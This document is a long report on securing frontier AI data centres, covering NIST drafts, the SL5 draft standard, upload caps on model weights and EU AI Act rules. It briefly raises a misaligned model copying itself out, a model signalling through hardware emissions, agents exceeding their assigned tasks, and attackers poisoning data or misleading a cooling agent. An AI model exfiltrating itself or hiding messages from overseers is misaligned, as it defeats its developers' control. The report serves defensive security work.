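Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant. Besides the BMC, they discuss UEFI, the software that starts a server before the operating system loads. An implant there can survive a factory reset and a new hard drive. An attacker can plant one after taking over the BMC or, more simply, by renting the whole server, altering its firmware, handing it back and waiting for the next customer. A developer that rents accelerators should therefore ask how the operator checks firmware between customers.

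Many AI data centres run several customers' software on the same server, each in a container or virtual machine that is supposed to keep it separate from everything else. A malicious customer may break out and access other customers' memory. It could also slow down their software by using up shared resources, or attack the equipment through its power use and heat.

Guo and Tomlinson argue that intense demand has produced a concentrated, poorly secured supply chain. They extend the threat to data and models. Because training is expensive, developers often build on other people's models and datasets, which attackers may have poisoned. In 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code in projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share their work. Frontier developers train their own models but still use a great deal of outside data and software.

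When training runs across several sites, an attacker could intercept the traffic between them or alter it in transit. Guo and Tomlinson offer no specific remedy. The obvious one is to encrypt and authenticate all the traffic, but the equipment must do this fast enough to keep accelerators hundreds of kilometres apart synchronised.

Their general remedies are sound and mostly familiar:

- **Zero trust.** The system authenticates every user, device and program continuously, even inside the network, so that a stolen login opens as little as possible.
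- **Trusted hardware.** Operators can use a hardware root of trust and confidential computing.
- **Human approval.** A person must confirm critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
- **Rate limits.** Some high-security facilities can cap the speed at which data enters and leaves.
- **Fault-tolerant training.** After a failure, the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of a training step instead of going back to a checkpoint.

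Human approval would be as valuable for exporting weights as for releasing a model. Recomputing lost steps might let the developer save checkpoints less often, which would leave fewer copies for a thief to find. Zero trust is harder to apply to the fabric between accelerators, because authorising each exchange separately could slow training severely. Guo and Tomlinson say that organisations can balance security with performance, but they don't show how to do so for the fabric.

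Both documents describe the security of a shared AI data centre as a joint responsibility. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, notes that they still assign their remedies mainly to operators. This could mislead a reader at the example facility, because NIST uses "operator" to mean whoever runs the computing environment, and at that facility the developer runs it. The company that owns the building would have few duties under the draft.

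The draft has no numbered controls, so an auditor could not assess a company against it. Guo and Tomlinson present their analysis as a foundation for the established standards that the field still lacks. Compliance is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein expects the final text to influence government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

### Copying a model through its answers

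Distillation attacks, one of the threats in the draft, require no access to a model's weights. An attacker sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. Guo and Tomlinson treat this as theft of intellectual property and note that Anthropic has reported cases.

Facility security cannot close this route, because the attacker uses the product as any customer would. Suppose that an attacker wants a million answers of about six kilobytes each:

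1,000,000 × 6 kilobytes = 6 gigabytes

That is 0.3 per cent of the size of the example weights. Even the cap on outgoing traffic described earlier, 12.5 megabytes a second, would let it through in eight minutes. Nor would the number of questions necessarily look suspicious if the attacker spread them over 1,000 accounts and 100 days:

1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10 questions a day from each account

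Many ordinary customers ask more than that, so the defender has to find a pattern across the accounts, such as similar questions, shared payment details or unusually systematic coverage of one subject. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging both questions and answers, and using AI to evaluate prompts before the model responds. ETSI likewise recommends monitoring for attempts to steal a model, using a service that needs no knowledge of the model's internals. Neither gives figures for how well such detection works.

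These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but a developer could rule it out only by giving no outside users access to the model. The example facility has no customers during training, so the problem starts only when the developer releases the model, probably from a different data centre. A competitor could therefore imitate the model a few months after its release even if the developer had protected the training site perfectly.

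Distillation is still less damaging than theft of the weights. Someone who steals the weights has the complete model immediately, while distillation produces an imitation that may be weaker than the original or lack abilities that the questions didn't cover. The attacker must also pay for the answers and for training the imitation.

### The building, the staff and the suppliers

Guo and Tomlinson restrict their draft to the computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling control systems, the staff and the supply chain to a related initiative. They describe some threats from insiders and suppliers, but that initiative is supposed to cover them fully.

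That effort was at an early stage in the summer of 2026. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced an online workshop for 22 and 23 July, organised with the US military's supercomputing programme, to hear from government, industry and universities. Two of the four discussion groups on the published agenda (NIST, 2026) covered the missing subjects, one facilities and staff and the other supply chains. A session on the second day covered construction, physical security and the control of power and cooling. A speaker in that session from the computer maker HPE was to discuss AI agents that manage liquid cooling and energy use. Such agents might save power, but an attacker who misled one could stop the pumps without breaking into the controls.

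Tomlinson was also due to present a framework for an AI data centre security standard, so NIST had at least begun to plan the wider document. The agenda lists only titles and speakers, not decisions.

NIST published the draft on the computing environment four days after the workshop and took comments until 25 September. By early December it did not appear to have released the comments, a revised version or a companion draft on buildings and people. The comments are subject to release under the US Freedom of Information Act, so a researcher could request them to find out what cloud companies had asked for.

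Dividing the work is practical because few people understand both firmware and building security, but there is a risk that both documents miss something. When a technician at the example facility replaces a server, the technician's background is a personnel matter, the server's origin is a supply chain matter, and only the firmware belongs to the computing environment. An attacker needs a weakness in only one of these areas. Until the companion text exists, the developer has to use other sources, such as ISO/IEC 22237 for the building, to cover what is missing.

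Incident response is also a separate project. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its general incident guidance to AI. The new guidance would cover attacks on models and their infrastructure. The plan follows a workshop that NIST held under a federal directive, which also involves its AI centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Workshop participants warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can react. NIST also plans a separate document on AI agents that exceed their assigned tasks during training.

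### Overlays for supercomputers and AI systems

NIST intends to use overlays to turn its analysis into guidelines. Its catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, is too long for most organisations to adopt whole, so NIST provides three starting sets, called baselines, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay may add controls to a baseline, fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, or explain what a general rule means in practice.

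The overlay for supercomputers, SP 800-234, is finished. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) started from the moderate baseline and adapted 60 controls with extra guidance. The group included people from NASA, universities and national laboratories that run supercomputers, and it aimed for safeguards that would not slow the machines too much. Guo and Tomlinson report that supercomputing specialists have received the overlay well, but Guo led the work on both documents and is therefore not a neutral judge.

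NIST is also writing overlays for AI systems and set out their format in an annotated outline in January (NIST, 2026). Each entry lists a control, whether the moderate baseline already includes it, the stage of a model's life it applies to, and the known attacks it relates to. The proposed guidance for AC-6, the control on least privilege, extends the rule from people to "services, models, and pipelines". The example developer would therefore give the program that saves checkpoints its own account, with permission to write them but perhaps not to read old ones.

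The outline also selects SC-7(10), a control on preventing data from leaking out. None of the three baselines includes it, so a developer that adopted a baseline without the overlay could miss the safeguard that matters most against theft of the weights.

However, the first AI overlay has little to do with frontier training. It covers predictive AI, and its two examples are a system that forecasts when machinery will need repair and one that screens job applicants. The volume for AI developers would be much more relevant, and NIST plans to publish it after the volumes on predictive and generative AI. A final volume will cover AI agents.

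The work is also late. NIST had planned to issue the first two drafts by the end of June 2026, but the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which was updated in October, still listed the January outline as the latest draft. The most visible change since then is the project's name, which used to refer to "Securing AI Systems". NIST changed it because a September executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST aims to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

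The overlays refer to NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks on machine learning, but in November NIST (2026) issued a new draft of the catalogue that concentrates on AI agents. NIST will presumably have to update the links between controls and attacks before it finishes the overlays.

Both the supercomputing overlay and the planned AI overlays start from a moderate-impact baseline. Under the US government's definitions, moderate impact means that a failure would cause serious harm, while high impact means severe or catastrophic harm. The moderate baseline is sensible for a system that screens job applicants, but it looks too low for a model that a hostile state might steal and misuse. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high-impact controls instead, and NIST has said that it will revisit the assumption for the AI overlays. If the baseline is too low, each developer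 must work out for itself which stronger controls to add, which is the work that an overlay is supposed to save.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

Companies that want an AI-specific list of controls today can also use the AI Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published in July 2025. The first version has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and is meant for AI systems in the cloud. It also shows how responsibility is divided among the cloud provider, the company that supplies the model and the companies that build on it.

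| Document | Status | Contents | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Published in May 2026 | Requirements and advice for the design of AI computing platforms | The buyer or a testing company, with tests of its own |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Draft of July 2026 | Threats to AI data centres and possible remedies | Nobody, since it contains no controls |
| NIST SP 800-234 | Final since May 2026 | 60 controls adapted to supercomputers | An assessor who follows NIST's procedures for SP 800-53 |
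| NIST's AI overlays | Outline of January 2026 | Controls for using and developing AI | Nobody yet |
| AI Controls Matrix | Published in July 2025 | 243 control objectives for AI in the cloud | The company itself, which can publish its answers in the Alliance's registry |

The matrix is the easiest of these to use in a contract, because a customer can ask for a completed questionnaire. It covers a wide range of AI services but is less specific about hardware than ETSI's text. For the example facility, the developer could use the matrix to organise its policies and the supercomputing overlay to adapt its controls to the cluster. ETSI's specification would be most useful earlier, when the developer is choosing servers, because a manufacturer cannot easily add a root of trust or a hardware partition to an accelerator it has already sold.

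## The draft standard for resisting nation-states (SL5)

A developer that put all 262 of RAND's SL3 controls in place would still not be ready for attacks by the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026) is a first attempt to set out the controls that would be needed.

### Authors, attacker and lead times

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, is a project of a US non-profit. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner as the task force's leaders and about 50 participants from AI companies, chip makers, data centre operators and government. By the time of the draft, the technical group alone had 100 people. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but add that these contributors don't necessarily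 endorse the whole text.

The assumed attacker is the one at the top of RAND's scale, a state operation with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to a billion dollars. The budget is less extravagant than it sounds. On the earlier invented figures, the example cluster costs 1.92 million dollars a day to run:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,920,000 = 521 days

A state that wanted the model could therefore spend as much stealing it as the developer spends running the cluster for 17 months.

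Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research. Such a company would earn less of its money by selling access to its best model and more by using it internally, so it could more easily accept an isolated network. The draft also has wider aims than RAND's levels for weights, covering integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, and research methods, inputs and outputs as well as weights. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leave specific measures against it to later versions.

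The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Companies can change a password rule quickly, but they need much longer to rebuild a data hall, redesign a chip or vet hundreds of staff. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* in 2025 that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted" to the necessary level.

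As a result, a developer could meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still fall well short of SL5. The plan is to build the complete version on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, its rules for cloud systems that hold secret information.

The text has changed little since March. A web copy marked as updated in June is still version 0.1 and has 43 controls in ten families, all of them additions to the NIST catalogue, SP 800-53.

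### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The design has an outer network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network, and smaller areas within it, called Weight Enclaves, for the systems that handle the weights directly. At the example facility, the division might look like this:

| Area | What it holds | What may cross its boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Outside data that awaits screening | Data that passes the screening may move inwards |
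| SL5 Network | Researchers' terminals, experiments and less sensitive models | Encrypted traffic to the developer's other SL5 sites |
| Weight Enclave | The model, and the machines that train, run or examine it | Signed code and requests inwards; a limited flow of outputs outwards |

An enclave runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't experiment with code interactively alongside the weights. Experiments that AI models write and run take place on confined machines in the outer network, where the rules are looser.

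Operations on the weights need two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. If one custodian in 200 were corrupt and the developer paired them at random, the chance that both members of a pair were corrupt would be:

1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000

A foreign intelligence service would try to recruit two people who work together, which makes the real risk higher. For this reason, NIST suggests rotating the duty.

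The design does not accommodate systems that the public can reach. If the developer later sold access to the same model from an ordinary data centre, a thief would target that data centre instead. SL5 therefore makes most sense for a model that stays inside the company or has not yet been released.

### Rooms built to the rules for classified material

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) is the US government's rule for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where staff handle its most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the rule by replacing classified information with other secrets and covered models, which are the models the developer has decided to protect at this level. Every machine on the SL5 Network, including the terminals in a distant office, must be in a room of this kind, which the draft calls a Red Zone.

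The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier that also muffles speech. The draft forbids windows unless a safety code requires them. It also forbids wireless devices, cameras and microphones, so a recorder like the one found at OpenAI would violate it anywhere in the room. Pipes and cables may pass through the walls only if the barrier stays intact around them.

Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock the secret material in approved containers, and within five if they don't. Staff can't lock a running cluster in a container, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply to a data hall. The guards in the earlier example took eight minutes, which would be too slow even though the doors held for 11.

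The draft also requires TEMPEST measures, the government's protections against emanations. Shielding stops radio signals at the edge of the room, and special power equipment prevents anyone from learning about the computation by measuring the electricity supply. Ordinary building classes do not limit emanations.

Racks in a Weight Enclave need a second shield of their own, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies. Decibels are logarithmic:

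10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10,000,000,000

The draft standard allows only one ten-billionth of a signal's power to get through the shielding. The inner shield protects against a receiver smuggled into the room. Thiergart and colleagues also raise the possibility that an advanced model could send messages by varying its own hardware's emissions.

Shielding racks would be a large job. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), a standard cabinet holds four AI servers, so the example facility's 5,000 servers would need 1,250 shielded racks. Racks that use more than 100 kilowatts also need liquid cooling, and signals can escape through every opening for a coolant pipe. It is undecided whether the full 100 decibels is necessary. A NIST (2026) workshop agenda from July lists a talk by a co-author of the draft on "AI705", an adaptation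 of ICD 705 to AI data centres, so work on this part continues.

A government agency normally accredits a SCIF, but under the draft the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager does it. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any meaningful assurance. Their doubt is justified, because refusing to approve a finished building would mean telling the officer's own employer that it had wasted a lot of money.

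These rooms protect better against spying than against bombing. Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The draft's aims include availability, but its physical controls concentrate on intrusion and leaks.

### Vetted staff and checked suppliers

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. All staff fill in a private version of the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview employees and their references. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also monitors the most trusted staff most closely.

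Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. This would change daily life at the example facility, where technicians carry out about 27 repairs a day. If each repair takes two hours and needs two people:

27 × 2 × 2 = 108 hours of work a day, or between 13 and 14 eight-hour shifts

An outside technician would add a third person to the visit. The developer would need dozens of highly vetted people to keep the servers running, and a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit any of them. Designs that need fewer repairs, or that let failed servers wait for a single weekly visit, would improve security and save wages.

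The draft mostly applies existing NIST guidance to suppliers. The developer keeps a list of suppliers ranked by importance, buys critical parts from more than one supplier where it can, and passes its security terms down to subcontractors. It inspects critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards, for example with X-rays. It also tests the security features of a sample of accelerators. Sampling is a good way to find a flaw that every chip shares, but not to find a single altered chip.

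According to the Gladstone report that TIME describes, one attack costing as little as 20,000 dollars could disable a two-billion-dollar data centre for six months to a year. The public version omits the method, so outsiders can't check the claim. Some of the downtime would be spent waiting for replacements, because many critical components come mostly or entirely from China and have long order queues. Keeping spare transformers and pumps could therefore matter as much as shielding racks.

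### The cap on outgoing data

The draft's last defence against theft of the weights is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are such large files that even a thief who controls every server inside would need a long time to copy them out if the only way out is a slow link. Anthropic has since adopted upload limits, according to Rinberg, a researcher who has worked on them.

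The two terabytes of weights at the example facility contain 16 trillion bits. The time to copy them depends on the link:

At 10 gigabits a second: 16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

At 1 megabit a second: 16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 16,000,000 seconds, or about 185 days

To make the theft take a year, the developer would divide the same number of bits by the number of seconds in a year:

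16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 31,536,000 = about 507,000 bits a second, or 0.5 megabits

Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to choose a limit that suits the size of its model and the attacker it expects. Hardware must enforce the limit so that an intruder can't raise it by changing a setting. A year is a sensible target if the developer will have replaced the model by then, although a stolen model that can help design weapons stays dangerous after it is out of date.

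Even at half a megabit a second, the link could carry about ten six-kilobyte text answers a second, or 900,000 a day. That is plenty for a thousand researchers, who could each receive 900 a day. A public service with millions of users would need far more, and *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues) points out that a company can't set the cap below what its customers need.

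The developer can save capacity by keeping bulky work inside the enclave. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, sending totals instead of raw results, or having the model send out only a plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside carries out. The cap only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs, and Thiergart and colleagues say a developer needs other controls when they aren't.

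The limit must also apply to all copies combined. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own half-megabit link, a thief inside all of them could take a different tenth of the model from each and have the whole model in five weeks. Even a limit this low would not stop the theft of research methods.

### How compression weakens the cap

The sums so far assume that the thief sends the file as it is. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that an attacker can shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. For the example model behind a one-megabit link:

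185 days ÷ 16 = about 12 days

185 days ÷ 100 = about 2 days

The same paper uses a simple formula for the chance that a theft succeeds. If the defenders have a probability p of noticing it on any day and it takes T days, the thief escapes notice with probability (1 − p)^T. With a 1 per cent daily chance of detection:

Without compression: 0.99¹⁸⁵ = 16 per cent

With 16-fold compression: 0.99¹² = 89 per cent

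Compression would therefore probably allow a theft that would otherwise probably fail. To make the theft take a year again, the developer would have to lower the cap from 507 kilobits a second to about 32 for 16-fold compression, or five for 100-fold. At five kilobits a second, the thousand researchers could receive about 9,000 answers a day, or nine each.

Defenders can also use compression. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that ordinary language compresses very well, generally better than weights do, which allows a lower cap for the same number of answers. It also proposes that a weaker model write all full answers for outside users. The weaker model would ask the most capable model short questions and receive replies of a few bits. A thief can still gain more from compression than the defender, because the thief may accept a slightly damaged copy of the model, while researchers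 want their answers intact.

The thief also has to run the compression program, and a Weight Enclave runs only signed code, so the thief would have to defeat that control first. The cap works best together with such controls, even though the draft presents it as the one that remains effective when the others fail.

Leaks that nobody can fully stop may be acceptable if they are very slow. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, argues for tolerating small leaks because it makes the defences much cheaper. At five kilobits a second, a model of 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each would take over three years to leak out. But 100-fold compression would cut that to about 13 days, so tolerating small leaks is safer for large models than for small ones.

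### Why the cap obstructs training across several sites

When several data centres train one model together, they have to keep combining their changes to the weights. Each parameter has one change, so at two bytes per change, a full set for the example model is two terabytes, the same size as the weights. Ordinary training needs an exchange at every step, and under the half-megabit cap a single exchange would take a year. A link fast enough for these exchanges could transmit the weights just as quickly.

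Thiergart and colleagues therefore confine each enclave to one building and forbid direct network connections between enclaves. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. One courier a day with two terabytes is equivalent to:

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 86,400 = about 185 megabits a second

That is 365 times the cap, but it arrives once a day, so each site would have to train by itself for a day before combining its results with the others. The draft mentions this as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and accepts that training across sites may prove infeasible. It would not allow Microsoft's approach of joining distant data centres with dedicated fibre.

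Backups raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A 14-terabyte snapshot would take seven years to reach another region under the cap, so it would have to go by courier as well. Each trip needs guards, and the drive could bring malicious code into the receiving enclave.

### What the draft asks of accelerators

An ordinary accelerator obeys the server it sits in, known as its host. If an intruder takes over the host, the accelerator's memory is exposed. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, and Irregular, an AI security company, notes that RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends it for SL4 and SL5. Under the draft, the accelerator must protect itself from its own host:

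1. The accelerator starts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and proves its identity and software to others with a key built into the chip.
2. Data arrives encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory before decrypting it.
3. The accelerator runs only signed code, and encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators.
4. It encrypts the results before it gives the host access to that memory again.

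The weights are unencrypted only inside the accelerator, during computation. The accelerator therefore also has to resist tampering, for example by erasing its secrets when it detects someone trying to open it.

Current products do part of this. Thiergart and colleagues cite NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which rely on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the accelerator. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, leaves the main processor out of the trusted part of the system, so the approach is at least possible.

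The more serious gap is that commercial vendors generally don't promise to resist physical attacks, though academic researchers have shown that people with access to the hardware can defeat some confidential computing protections. Excluding these attacks is reasonable for cloud customers who mainly fear other customers, but technicians at the example facility handle the servers every day, and a state with a billion dollars could bribe one or place its own. Until the chips can better resist such attacks, the developer has to rely on guards, escorts and locked racks.

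Even if all code is signed, a hostile host could move data out step by step by running approved operations in an unintended order. The draft suggests that firmware accept only approved sequences, or that the developer merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of them leaks data. Merging operations needs no help from the chip maker but makes the developer's software more complicated.

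More than 20 leaders and experts ranked areas of AI security by importance for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Demand for better hardware exists, but chip makers need years to respond. Security features must be in a chip's design before it goes to the factory, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate now with suppliers that already sell everything they can make.

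Government could help with some of this. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's work on the original levels, recommends that US agencies release or license anti-tamper technology they have kept to themselves, and that they set up laboratories where specialists try to break into AI hardware.

### RAND's design for running models securely

Many of these problems come from training, which needs enormous internal traffic and constantly changing code. Running a finished model, known as inference, is simpler. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that do only that:

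| | SL5 draft | RAND's secure inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developing, training and using models within a company | Running models that somebody has already trained |
| Software | Signed code in enclaves, with freer experiments outside | Fixed |
| Connections | Encrypted links between sites, and a cap on what leaves an enclave | Few, and through one-way links |
| Method | Additions to a general catalogue of controls | A special design, with mathematical proofs for critical parts |
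| Readiness | Needs accelerators that go beyond today's products | Possible now with proven technology, according to RAND |

The one-way links are data diodes. A typical diode has a transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel backwards, whatever the software does. A diode that brings questions in therefore can't carry the model's weights out. But the answers still have to leave, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the model in them, so the outward path would also need a low speed limit or strict checks.

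RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most purposes. It recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An agency could accept such limits to analyse intelligence with a powerful model, but they would prevent a company from updating its chatbot every week.

In an earlier presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) explain the reasoning behind similar choices. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent and cut every step and feature the data centre could do without. The resulting site has no networking, few people, restricted deliveries and unchanging software, and its users accept delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited potential. If they are right, the SL5 draft has a harder task than RAND's design,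 because a research company needs general-purpose systems.

RAND's centre also would not protect the weights before they arrived, so a state could already have copied them during training at the example facility.

### The draft's open questions

Thiergart and colleagues list three main uncertainties. The first is whether a private company can vet people well enough. It can check public records and call former employers, but it can't search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign service. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict the monitoring of staff. Thiergart and colleagues have yet to decide how to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard. They suggest that classified contracts, information sharing or new laws could involve the government. Nevo points to nuclear power, where US regulations already provide for special screening.

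Poisoned data may be harder still. The draft requires the developer to hold outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing what the software flags. But the authors acknowledge that today's detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Research that Help Net Security describes found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a model stays nearly constant however large the training set is. Suppose that 500 poisoned documents are enough, and that the filter catches 99 per cent of them. The attacker then has to plant:

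500 ÷ 0.01 = 50,000 documents

In a training set of a billion documents, that is one in 20,000. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, reviewers would have a million false alarms to check. The draft lets them check a sample instead of every flagged document, which would keep the work manageable but weaken the safeguard.

The third uncertainty is whether the protections for links between sites would be enough over long distances against an attacker with years to work on them. The outer network may span several cities, and each link needs at least two encryption devices from different makers in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone also need hardened, alarmed conduits, even when the traffic is encrypted. If these measures aren't enough, researchers in San Francisco couldn't safely use a cluster in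 Texas except by sending drives back and forth.

It is also unclear how anyone would test whether a facility meets SL5. A developer can hire ten good hackers to imitate a criminal gang, but no company offers to simulate a billion-dollar state operation. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems with their real methods. Without such exercises, the evidence that a developer had reached SL5 would be mostly documents.

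### Cost and research speed

The most obvious objection to SL5 is its cost. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and expects that the government would have to own them. The estimate appears to cover whole data centres, which are extremely expensive anyway, so it doesn't show how much the security adds. Thiergart and colleagues give no estimate. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* recommends secure rooms for outside auditors of AI models and suggests that these can easily be cost-effective, but leaves the analysis for later. The cost of a room for a few auditors would also be a poor guide to the cost of shielding 1,250 racks.

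Supporters reply that companies don't have to pay for everything at once. Nevo recommends starting with small pilot sites for inference, which could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. Meanwhile, a developer can choose a building with room for shielding, negotiate over future chips, and decide later whether to complete the work. This is a good argument for the cheap preparations but a weaker one for the expensive ones, because a company that has built continuous walls and shielded its data halls has spent much of the money whether or not it ever uses SL5.

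Many researchers would object more strongly to the loss of speed. They could no longer look up a fix online from their main workstation, test code directly on the weights or work from home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect major organisational trade-offs when a company protects its methods at the two highest levels. In money, a 5 per cent slowdown of the example cluster would waste:

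1,920,000 × 365 × 0.05 = about 35 million dollars a year

The larger disadvantage would be falling behind a competitor that had not accepted the same rules. Nevo considers this one of the main reasons market forces alone won't produce enough security.

The draft responds by applying the strictest rules only inside the enclaves and letting most experiments run outside them. That would help researchers who can work with smaller models, but not those who need to examine the main model's weights all day. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a list of advice for heads of security, advises companies to start early, let staff try a rough version and fix what annoys them. A company that waits until the danger is urgent will have to force an untested system on everyone, which would slow research much more.

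Trials would show how large the slowdown is. The task force is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme that lists one of the draft's authors. A useful trial would compare the progress of a team doing its normal work under the SL5 rules for a few months with that of a similar team working without them.

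## Laws, export rules and company commitments that call for a standard

No developer has to follow the SL5 draft, and ISO/IEC 27001 certification is voluntary by default. A voluntary standard binds a company only when a law, contract, export licence or enforceable promise penalises the company for not complying. At the example facility, AI laws mostly apply to the developer, and data centre laws mostly apply to the operator.

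### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is too vague to guide engineers, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies.

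The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full the chapter containing the Code's security rules. Each signatory defines a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The list therefore always includes criminals and dishonest staff, which ISO/IEC 27001 does not guarantee. The Code does not name states, so a developer that expects attacks from them has to add them itself.

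The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, was stricter and set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final security commitment and its appendix of safeguards do not mention any RAND level. The final Code cites RAND's 2024 report only as an example of guidance with which signatories can compare their safeguards when they report to the regulator. SL3 concerns criminals and insiders, so the final text covers much the same attackers, but it no longer specifies how capable an assessor should assume they are.

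The appendix is still fairly specific:

| Safeguard in the Code | What it would mean at the example facility |
|---|---|
| A registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights | The developer lists local disks and distant backups as well as the main checkpoint store |
| Strong encryption, with keys in a dedicated security chip | A thief could not read a disk taken from the repair room |
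| Limits on how much interfaces to the weights can output | A stolen account could copy the model only slowly |
| A check at least every six months on who may reach the weights | A leaver's forgotten account could survive for up to six months |
| Background checks on anyone who might gain access to the weights | The developer has to write checks on the operator's technicians into the lease |
| Regular searches of data centres for unauthorised people and devices | The operator's guards may do the searching, but the developer answers for it |

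A signatory may replace any of the listed safeguards with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change in its report. It needs independent security reviews only if it judges its own expertise inadequate. The security commitment also stops applying to a model once someone has published the weights of a more capable one. That exemption is sensible with regard to theft, because a thief could download the better model instead.

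The Code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident, which signatories have five days to report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In 2023, OpenAI decided not to tell the public or the FBI about a breach. Such a decision would be harder to repeat under this kind of rule, although the hacker in that case took no weights.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that deficient security can cost a company 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover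 of 20 billion euros, the limit would be:

20,000,000,000 × 0.03 = 600 million euros

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them and that some of the questions concerned copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes other questions about how developers protect models against physical, human and AI-related risks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Such requests come before any formal investigation, so they don't mean the Office has found a breach of the law.

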